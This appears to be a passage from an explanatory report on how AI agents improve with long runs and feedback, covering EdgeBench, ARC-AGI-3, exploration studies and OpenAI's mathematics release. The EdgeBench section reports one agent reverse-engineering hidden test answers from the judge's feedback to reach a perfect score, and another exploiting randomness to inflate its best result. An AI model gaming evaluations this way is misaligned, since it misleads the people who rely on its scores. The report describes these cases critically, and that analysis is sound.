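The three benchmarks' results conflict less than they seem to. Preventing an agent from stopping gives it another attempt but doesn't by itself raise that attempt's chance of success. In AutoLab, each measurement shows the agent whether its last change helped, and the agent can build on the improved code. In PushBench, an agent that resubmits the same files gains nothing from working longer until it is reminded of what it has done. In PlanBench-XL, the agent learns that its answer is wrong but not which step went wrong.

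Good feedback is not enough if the agent has no further ideas or believes none exist. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a long run in which agents were speeding up code for a graphics processor. The agents repeatedly declared their programs optimal and waited, even after restarts and prompts to continue.

A run that has stopped improving may still be worth continuing. *Long-Horizon Scaling* used the recorded AutoLab runs to work out how different harness rules would have scored. Starting a fresh run whenever the agent quit, and keeping the best result, would have added 4.4 points. Also restarting whenever a run had gone 20% of its budget without an improvement would have scored 4.6 points lower than restarting only when the agent quit. Even after 30% of the budget without an improvement, continuing beat a fresh run by an average of 6.2 points, because the fresh run had to begin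 from the slow starting code.

After a dry spell, a run was slightly less likely to improve in the next stretch, but its improvements were no smaller. The size of an improvement depended on how far the run was below the level that other runs had reached. When a run 10 points behind others of the same model improved, its jump was 6.5 points larger. The most successful rule therefore compared each run with other models' scores on the same task and stopped the run when little seemed left to gain.

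Nobody has such scores for a problem that is new to every model, so the agent or its developers must judge what remains possible in some other way. The AutoLab results also end with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Infrathon, a November 2026 benchmark that *Long-Horizon Scaling* cites, includes a small test that kept agents from stopping. In three selected runs, agents that had declared their work complete then raised their scores by 7% to 25%, though three chosen examples cannot establish how often this happens.

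## EdgeBench: twelve hours and more of learning from feedback

In AutoLab, agents that kept working tended to score higher, but more capable agents may have had more reason to continue. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses longer runs and includes a direct comparison with independent restarts. ByteDance Seed, the AI research team of the Chinese technology company ByteDance, released the benchmark in July 2026. It has 134 tasks in six families.

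| Family | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Map polluted groundwater from a few monitoring wells |
| Software engineering | 36 | Rewrite the program git in another language |
| Optimisation | 19 | Plan delivery routes with fixed time windows |
| Professional work | 19 | Find fraud rings among insurance claims |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | Complete large computer-checked proofs |
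| Games | 8 | Write a program that plays NetHack |

The researchers recorded how long human experts needed for some of the tasks. The average was 57 hours per task and the maximum was 320. Five models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours per attempt. These attempts and some longer runs totaled about 38,000 hours of work.

### Two kinds of feedback

The agent works in a closed workspace where it can run tests, simulations and timing scripts without limit. This local feedback is fast, but it covers only part of what counts towards the score. For the rest, the agent submits its work to the judge, a separate program with hidden test cases. Depending on the task, the judge returns a score, a list of passed and failed tests, or a diagnosis. The agent must wait between submissions.

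The harness also copies the workspace at fixed intervals and has the judge score the copy. The agent never sees these scores, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions without giving it extra help. An agent's score at any moment is the best it has reached so far.

The harness resumes runs that crash and blocks agents from quitting early. EdgeBench therefore measures how well agents use 12 hours, but provides little evidence about whether they would have kept going on their own.

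### The learning curve

The table gives average scores out of 100 over all tasks.

| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All five models kept improving, but more and more slowly. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 12.3 points after the second hour, and more than half of that gain came by the fourth. Zhu and colleagues fitted each model's average with a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when time is on a logarithmic scale:

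S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^b).

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and b controls how sharply it rises around that time. With S_max = 60, t_mid = 2 hours and b = 1, the score is 60/(1 + 1) = 30 at 2 hours and 60/(1 + 1/6), or about 51, at 12 hours, and another 12 hours would add only about 4 points.

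The curve fits the averages almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for every model. It was at least 0.993 when the researchers extended some runs to 28 hours (80 tasks, four models) and others to 72 hours (18 tasks, two models). When fitted to the first 6.5 hours alone, the curve predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error below one point. However, the models gained only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little change to predict.

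Almost any flexible rising curve would also fit closely, because a best-so-far score can never fall and averaging hundreds of runs smooths out their jumps. Three other S-shaped curves had typical errors of 0.398 to 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot distinguish between the closest candidates, and they prefer the log-sigmoid for theoretical reasons.

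### Two explanations for one curve

The theory treats a task as a network of small units of score, such as a passed test or a proved lemma. Each unit the agent unlocks makes connected units easier to reach, as when getting a program to run makes later debugging possible. Learning is then the advance of the frontier between unlocked and locked units.

Let x be the unlocked share of the attainable score. Progress needs unlocked units to build on and locked units still to gain, so if the connections are spread evenly, its speed is proportional to x(1 − x). The theory also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching required. An agent that searches at a steady pace then advances with the logarithm of time, which gives

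dx/d(log t) = b·x(1 − x).

The solution is x/(1 − x) = (t/t_mid)^b, which is the fitted curve with x = S/S_max. Bottlenecks would break the pattern, because an agent stuck at one essential step cannot get around it by making progress elsewhere. The tasks must also have similar midpoints and speeds for their average to follow the same curve. This is doubtful, because ByteDance Seed's announcement of *EdgeBench* (2026) shows three typical shapes for individual results: steady improvement, a fast start followed by a plateau, and a long plateau followed by a breakthrough.

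Differences between tasks can produce the same curve without any learning. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance λ per hour of earning each point of the attainable score, however long it has already worked. After t hours, it has earned that point with probability 1 − exp(−λt). Suppose also that λ varies from point to point, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/t_mid, so that low rates are more common than high ones. The average over all points is then

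1 − 1/(1 + t/t_mid) = 1/(1 + t_mid/t),

which is exactly the EdgeBench formula with b = 1. With S_max = 55 and t_mid = 0.82 hours, this version comes within 0.3 points of all six published averages for Claude Opus 4.8, from 2 to 12 hours. The curve slows because the easy points go first, just as a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a hazard rate appear to fall.

Zhu and colleagues argue that repeated sampling does not explain the agents' improvement, partly because a Weibull curve, which they regard as the natural form for repeated sampling, fits worse than their own curve. But the difference is only 0.014 points out of 100, and sampling from a mixture of tasks can produce other curves, including theirs, so the shape of the curve cannot show whether the agents learned.

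### One long run against six short ones

The researchers also compared continuous work with repeated sampling. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks and divided the time in two ways. In one condition, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six independent two-hour attempts and carried nothing over between them, and the researchers counted only its best score. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the restarts 36.1.

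The researchers adapted the pass@k calculation to estimate what restarts achieve in less time. They took the best score from each possible group of k attempts and averaged those scores. If six two-hour attempts scored 10, 20, 20, 30, 30 and 40, the restart score would be 25 after two hours, about 31 after four and 40 after twelve.

The comparison holds the model, the tasks and the hours constant, so it is much better evidence of a benefit from experience than the rising curve is. The size of the benefit is less certain, because there were only 17 tasks and the final figure for restarts comes from a single set of six attempts on each. The two approaches may also have used different amounts of computing in the same number of hours.

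The 6.9-point gap reflects more than learning from failure, because a restart discards all the agent's work as well as what it has learned. Two hours may also be too short to finish a first working version of a large program. A fairer test of learning would let the restarted agent keep its files.

Another EdgeBench experiment comes close to this. It used the Ralph loop, a harness that repeatedly starts a new agent with an empty context in the same workspace and runs each agent for at most two hours. Each agent reads and updates a progress file, to which the harness adds the judge's feedback. On 14 tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 with the Ralph loop and 42.6 in an ordinary continuous session, while GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. Clearing the context did not lower average scores when the files, notes and feedback were kept. However, results on single tasks varied widely, with GPT-5.5 gaining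 24 points on one and losing 21 on another, so the small average differences could be chance. The value of the files alone is also unknown, because the loop kept the agents' written lessons too.

In another respect, the gap understates learning. An agent receives feedback throughout each two-hour attempt, so the restarts benefit from learning too. *SEAR* (2026), a robotics study that compared one long run with the best of three shorter ones, notes that both of its conditions allow learning, so the comparison tests how to divide a budget.

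Whether one continuous run beats several shorter attempts depends on how long the attempts are, and the EdgeBench comparison tested only two-hour attempts. Claude Opus 4.8's average over all tasks rose by 6.7 points between hours 2 and 4, so the short attempts ended while progress was still fast. Two six-hour attempts might have come much closer to the continuous run, or beaten it. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports results for a task called Graph Node Classification, a name that also appears in EdgeBench. Extending each session from 6 to 12 hours raised the average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. The longer session needed to gain about 3.4 points to match the best of several six-hour sessions on the same budget. Two agents working as a team for six hours each did better still, raising the average by 5.4 points.

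A restart gives an agent another chance at a lucky start but discards the accumulated work that a long run benefits from. *Long-Horizon Scaling* notes that restarts help when the time to success is heavy-tailed, meaning that some attempts take far longer than usual. An agent in one of those attempts does better to start over.

### Does a longer memory help?

An agent can keep a record of its experience in its context as well as in its files. When the context fills up, the harness replaces the older history with a summary that loses details. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this matters by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens.

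The longer context gave higher scores throughout, by 5.8 points at 2 hours and 4.4 points at 12. The slight narrowing suggests that the extra context helped more with the work itself, for example by keeping more of a large program in view, than with remembering earlier attempts. If memory were the main benefit, the gap should have widened as attempts accumulated. Memory could still account for part of the early gap, because an agent with the shorter context may have lost useful details in the first two hours.

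The advantage does not carry over to every task. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, a model plays the same obscure board game ten times and may take notes. Epoch AI compared runs that summarised the history at 250,000 tokens with runs that waited until the context was about 90% full. With the earlier summaries, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 3.4 percentage points higher and GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher, but Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Froger and colleagues had also seen models do worse with a larger context in long sessions. A long record evidently helps some models more than others, and it may help more with a single large project than with repeated games.

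### 224 submissions on one signal

One EdgeBench run shows how an agent can turn many failures into a lasting gain. The task was to reconstruct the analysis of the first gravitational wave detected, a signal from two merging black holes. The agent had to recover the waveform and frequency pattern at the Hanford and Livingston detectors, and the speed and separation of the black holes. GPT-5.5 submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours, and only 27 of those submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

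The first working version scored 42.8. Over the next few hours, the agent broke the mismatch between its waveforms and the published ones into smaller problems, such as locating the signal in time and aligning the two detectors. Seven of the 40 submissions in this phase improved the score, which reached 52.3.

Broad changes to the signal processing then stopped improving the score. The judge's separate scores for each component showed that the agent was losing the most points on the motion of the black holes, which was worth 30% of the total. The agent left the rest of its program alone and adjusted its estimate of the black holes' mass. Within an hour, it made 17 submissions, five of which helped. The motion score rose from 64 to 89 and the total from 52.3 to 59.7.

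The agent kept this part fixed for the rest of the run and worked on the remaining errors. Most of the late changes failed, but they helped narrow the search. The score for the Hanford waveform rose from 47 to 95, and the run ended at 67.0. In other runs, Zhu and colleagues saw weaker agents change several unrelated things at once or continue in a direction that feedback had already ruled out.

The result still fell well short of a good scientific analysis. Both frequency patterns scored below 45, and much of the improvement came from adjusting parameters until the output matched the target more closely. The researchers note that such adjustment does not replace a coherent method for processing the raw signal.

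### Are newer models learning faster?

Zhu and colleagues also estimate that the best agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. They selected 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar first scores, about 7 out of 100, and measured how much each model improved over two hours. GPT-5.5 gained roughly eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, which was released 221 days earlier. A larger share of the newer models' submissions set a new best score, though these models did not consistently submit more often.

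Models with similar first scores can still differ in ability. A stronger model may have better second and third ideas even if it ignores the feedback, and the researchers did not compare the gains with those from restarts. The gain also cannot keep doubling for long on the same tasks, because an agent that starts at 7 can gain at most 93 points. An eightfold increase therefore means that the earliest model gained less than 12.

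Epoch AI uses a better control to measure learning. In its board game, a model has eight playthroughs for practice and two that count, and its result is the better of those two. Epoch AI compares this with the better of two playthroughs by the same model without practice. The model has two chances at a lucky result in both cases, so a difference suggests that practice had an effect.

In July 2026, the differences were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more of the game's 21 objectives with practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. This is good evidence that recent models can learn from their own earlier attempts, although the gains are modest. Extending the series from 10 to 18 playthroughs added little, and Epoch AI saw models struggle because they kept trying the same strategies.

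### Feedback that research rarely provides

Frequent scoring can also let an agent raise its score without getting better at the problem. While building EdgeBench, the researchers gave agents a task about fluid flow around a cylinder. Over more than 400 submissions, one agent used the error reported for each test case to work out the hidden answers. It then submitted a table of those answers and scored a perfect 1.000, while the best physics-based solution scored 0.165. In NetHack, an agent made its program's behaviour more random. Its 311 submissions averaged 484, but the best scored 1,501, and a curve of the best score so far counts that luck as progress.

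The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, limited submissions and hid more of the detail in the feedback. Even so, the finished benchmark provides a ready-made way to tell which answers are better, which most research lacks. A scientist with a new theory may wait months for an informative experiment, and nobody can say what percentage of an unsolved problem is complete.

More time also produced no visible improvement on some of the hardest tasks. One task is to write computer-checked proofs about when certain simple programs halt, which would contribute to an open area of mathematics. All five models finished every valid run of it with a score of exactly 15. They all scored zero on another task, which involves simulating the behaviour of an interface between materials. The smooth average over 134 tasks hides these plateaus, and an agent working on a single new problem cannot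 use it to predict whether a flat score will end in a breakthrough.

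## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of computer games with no stated rules or goals. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning, with much less help than in EdgeBench, where an agent knows what it has to produce and receives feedback on what it submits. Some early mistakes are unavoidable, and the score depends on how quickly the player learns from them.

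### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 games, of which 25 are public. The foundation keeps the rest private and uses 55 of them to test commercial models. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Each game's first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

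The designers tried to make every game new to every player. They used no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and relied only on basic ideas such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity and characters that pursue goals. To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether a program at most half as long as two separate solutions could solve both. If so, the games were probably too similar.

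Nearly 500 members of the public tried out candidate games at a centre in San Francisco. About ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that each game met this threshold. People completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, according to the records that accompany ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

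People also stopped early. Failed attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes and successful ones 8.1, although testers could spend 20 minutes on a game. Moving on may have been sensible, since they earned $5 for each game they solved. Agents can't quit, because they must make a move every turn until the run ends. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures learning from failure but provides little evidence about premature stopping.

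### Counting actions

For each completed level, the score is

S = (h/a)²,

where a is the number of actions the agent used and h is the human baseline. If people need 10 actions and the agent needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and an unfinished level earns nothing. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them.

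Later levels carry more weight. In a game with seven levels, the weights run from 1 to 7, so the first level is worth 1/28 of the total. To save money, the harness stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. By then, finishing would earn only 4% of the level's score. An agent that persists by trying everything will therefore score almost nothing, even if it would eventually win.

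The baseline h was originally the action count of the second-best tester on each level. In April 2026, ARC Prize changed it to the median action count of testers who completed the level, because luck had too much influence on the best results. In one game, for example, an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution. Together with a higher cap, the change added about half a percentage point to scores. The new baseline still leaves out people who never finished the level, so a typical person scores well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

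A model can also make partial progress and still score very low. In the public game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first of seven levels in 37 actions and scored 2.04% for the game. Matching the human baseline on that level would have earned only 3.6%. It also completed the first of eight levels in ar25, but its score of 0.15% implies that it used about four times as many actions as the human baseline.

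### Three ways to misunderstand a game

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the private test games, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%. To find out why these two models scored so low, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 of their replays. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common types of failure but did not publish a count of each.

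In the most common type of failure, the model saw what an action did but did not work out its purpose. The game cd82 asks the player to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move that one key rotated the container, and by its sixth that another applied the paint. It never worked out how to use the two together, and it scored zero.

Models also mistook new games for old ones. In ls20, the player must work with combinations of keys. GPT-5.5 treated it as Breakout, the brick-breaking arcade game, and wasted its moves testing rules that did not apply.

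The remaining type involved winning a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of ka59 while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for the clicks to work anyway. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them, but by then Opus had turned its mistake into a rule that it should click each target to fill it, and it made no further progress. Winning the first level did more harm than failing it might have, because the win gave the model a reason to trust a false theory.

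Opus 4.7 tended to find rules quickly but hold on to wrong ones, while GPT-5.5 tended to consider more ideas, including right ones, but fail to settle on them. In ar25, where objects move as mirror images, Opus identified the reflection by its fourth move. GPT-5.5 also noticed it, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Opus's persistence with wrong rules is perseveration, even if its individual moves all differed. Telling GPT-5.5 to try something new would probably have made things worse, because it was already moving on from correct ideas.

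The test conditions differed between the models, which weakens this comparison. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to use a special mode that asked it to describe its thinking.

### What the harness threw away

The harness may also have caused some of GPT-5.5's wavering. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 13.3% on the public games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

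OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries. The score rose to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI did not report a separate score for each change. If GPT-5.5 ran under the original conditions, it too lost its reasons for preferring one theory to another before its next move.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted general settings of this kind, but not harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. One such harness, from Duke University, lets a model search its history with code. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in the official test and 97.1% with this harness. In another game, it scored zero with and without the harness.

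In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against its past moves, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games this way. This score somewhat overstates the harness's performance, because the researchers reran any game that scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result. Still, a model that had scored 13.3% evidently had much of the ability it needed, as long as something made it check its theories against the evidence.

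### GPT-6 Astra

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reported results from two harnesses on the private test games. The standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the model developer's memory features, which preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
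|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on how much it reasoned, but with the adapter, the amount of reasoning made very little difference. This fits OpenAI's explanation that a model without its earlier reasoning has to reconstruct its understanding of the game every turn, which takes effort and sometimes fails.

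The bottom row is harder to explain because the adapter still added more than 60 points with reasoning effort set to none, when the model should have little hidden reasoning to preserve. Some of the benefit must come from another source, such as a fuller record of earlier moves. ARC Prize reports no test that measures the two sources separately.

Unlike the agents in Recovery-Bench that inherited a weaker model's errors, Astra did far better when it had access to more of its own history than its notes contained. The games are deterministic, so a move that fails in a given situation will always fail there and is worth remembering.

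Astra's notes were still detailed. It invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" as part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened, the kind of check Opus 4.7 had needed in ka59.

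With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models seem to play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game, although ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved the games would need much more exploration than people do. Astra's run cost about $315 per game, compared with about $13 for a human tester before bonuses.

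### Exploring and using what is known

An agent can waste moves by failing to look for information it lacks or by failing to use information it has. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated these two errors in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. They placed 13 models in maps made of square cells. The agents saw only the cells they visited and the moves available from there. Each map contained tasks with meaningless names. The agent had to complete some tasks before others and reach a final one.

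At every step, the researchers listed the places worth heading for. If the agent knew of no task it could complete, these were the cells it had not yet seen, and a wasted move was an *exploration error*. If it knew where to find a final task that was ready to complete, that was the only destination listed, and a wasted move was an *exploitation error*. If exploring and completing a known task were both reasonable, a wasted move counted as both kinds of error.

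A move is wasted if it brings the agent no closer to any of these places. That rule alone would miss an agent that paces back and forth between two unexplored areas, since every step brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also tracked movement since the agent last made progress:

stale score = (E − V + 1) + extra crossings + extra visits.

V is the number of different cells the agent has visited in that time, and E is the number of different connections it has used between them, so E − V + 1 counts closed loops. Each visit to the same cell or crossing of the same connection after the second adds one to the stale score. When the agent has several possible destinations, a move that raises the score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them. The measure can therefore detect repetition even when the agent doesn't take identical actions in a row.

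Across the 13 models, success was closely related to exploration errors (R² = 0.947) but almost unrelated to exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). This result is partly built into the task, because an agent that never finds the necessary places cannot finish. The success rate of GPT-4.1, one of the weaker models, rose from 63% to 80% when the prompt told it to prioritise exploration and fell to 50% when the prompt favoured exploitation.

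An organised record of the map and tasks, supplied by the harness, helped more. It raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63.0% to 92.6% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 51.9% to 88.9%. Exploration errors fell by more than 80% for both. All the information in the record had already appeared in the agents' context, so the models had trouble keeping track of what they had seen.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved every map a few weeks after it had scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. The scoring and harnesses differ, and so does what the agent has to learn. On the maps, it already knows how the world works and lacks only the layout, while ARC-AGI-3 also requires it to discover the rules and the goal. Opus 4.6 could evidently search an unknown space but not form and test a theory of an unknown game.

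### From under 1% to 100%

The table shows how the leading scores on the private test games changed during 2026. It combines scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with those from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, for the latest models on the standard harness. A dash means neither source gives a score.

| Model | Month | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
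| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

Better memory accounts for only part of the rise. Scores in the standard harness went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, so the models themselves became much better at learning the games. When Claude Opus 5 quadrupled the record in July, it completed five games that no model had solved before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed this to stronger logical reasoning.

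Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose, because Gemini 3 used their colour code without being told about it. ARC Prize deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but does not rule it out. If such training did raise the scores, they partly reflect preparation for this kind of game.

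Not all models have this ability. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% in October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.4%. A good harness can greatly improve an open model's score, however. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of a contest held without internet access. Its agents test ideas in short bursts of moves and keep files of confirmed rules and ruled-out hypotheses. The files are meant to prevent both failures in the replay review by making it harder to forget a right idea or return to a wrong one. Frieder credits the result to many design choices rather than any single component.

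ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and people have solved every one. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4 will include tasks that require new ideas.

Deterministic games also leave out the noise that most experimenters face. If a key rotates an object once, it will do so again under the same conditions, so one observation can establish a fact, whereas a good laboratory result may be luck. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of simulated experiments with noisy readings. Each model had to decide when to test a new candidate and when to retest a promising one. Three used most of the budget on retests, partly because they ran short of new candidates worth trying. On an artificial set of candidates, another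 model trusted single readings too readily, and all five chose worse candidates than a simple scripted strategy did. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced retesting and, on real protein data, led two of them to much better choices.

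## Unsolved mathematics and research work

People had solved every game in ARC-AGI-3 before any model played it, but an open problem in mathematics has no known solution, so a model cannot succeed by remembering one. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 open problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

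Full solutions make up 63% of the 372 results, and another 27% settle special cases, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. One of the major results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on the centre line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians could exclude them only from a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges. The model's 199-page proof excludes them from an eighth of the strip on each side. (A proof of the full hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November.)

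### One prompt and three hours

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. OpenAI also told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

A model given a single prompt can still make many attempts. In a run of several million tokens, it could try an approach, fail and switch to another dozens of times, or it could find the right approach at once and spend the rest of the run on details. The finished paper could look the same in both cases, although only the first would show persistence.

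Some mathematicians see persistence in AI's mathematical results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture that Paul Erdős had posed 80 years earlier. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom as saying that AI often succeeds by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed". His comment is an expert's impression of where the successful ideas lie, and it doesn't measure how many approaches the model tried.

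OpenAI's statement about single prompts also describes the runs that produced papers, so it does not specify how many runs each problem received. If all 4,000 problems were equally hard, about 372 results could come from one run per problem with a 9.3% chance of success, or from ten independent runs per problem, each with a chance of just under 1%.

The cost of the failures matters too. The three-hour average appears to cover only the problems with a result. If the model spent an average of f hours on each of the other 3,628 problems, the full cost of a result in hours was

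3 + (3,628/372)f ≈ 3 + 9.75f.

A model that spent half an hour on each problem it failed to solve would have used about 8 hours per result. One that spent three hours on each would have used 32 hours per result, and one that spent 30 hours on each would have used nearly 300. The first and last models could both have a 9% success rate, but the first might solve many more problems if it kept going, while the last has probably tried most of its ideas.

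OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) complained that outsiders could not tell whether the model had worked in one pass or iteratively, which is still true for most of the results. He also wrote that nothing was known about the failure rate, but the figure of 4,000 problems implies a rate of about 91%.

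OpenAI released an earlier set of ten results in the summer of 2026. The tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000, or $200 per solution, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) repeats an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried around 500 problems. If the rumour is true and each failure cost as much as a success, the cost including failures was about $10,000 per solution.

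### Checking the proofs

A system that makes many attempts also needs a way to recognise the one that works. Much of the October release used Lean for this, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code.

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but it cannot check that this statement matches the theorem in the paper. Xena, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless version lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a properly written statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

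Xena found that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's release, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered everything, and Xena suspects that the company published some formalisations before they were finished.

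OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release, and none of them had Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

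The sign error is a failure of intrinsic self-correction, since the model finished a long argument without noticing it. A formal proof in Lean would have exposed the error, because Lean rejects any step that does not follow. The error also shows how mistakes spread when a system builds on its own results. One proof in the release, that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new papers released with it.

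Like the judge in EdgeBench, Lean gives an agent a fast and reliable signal that something is wrong. The compiler can identify the step that fails, but it cannot show whether a different approach would get further.

### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

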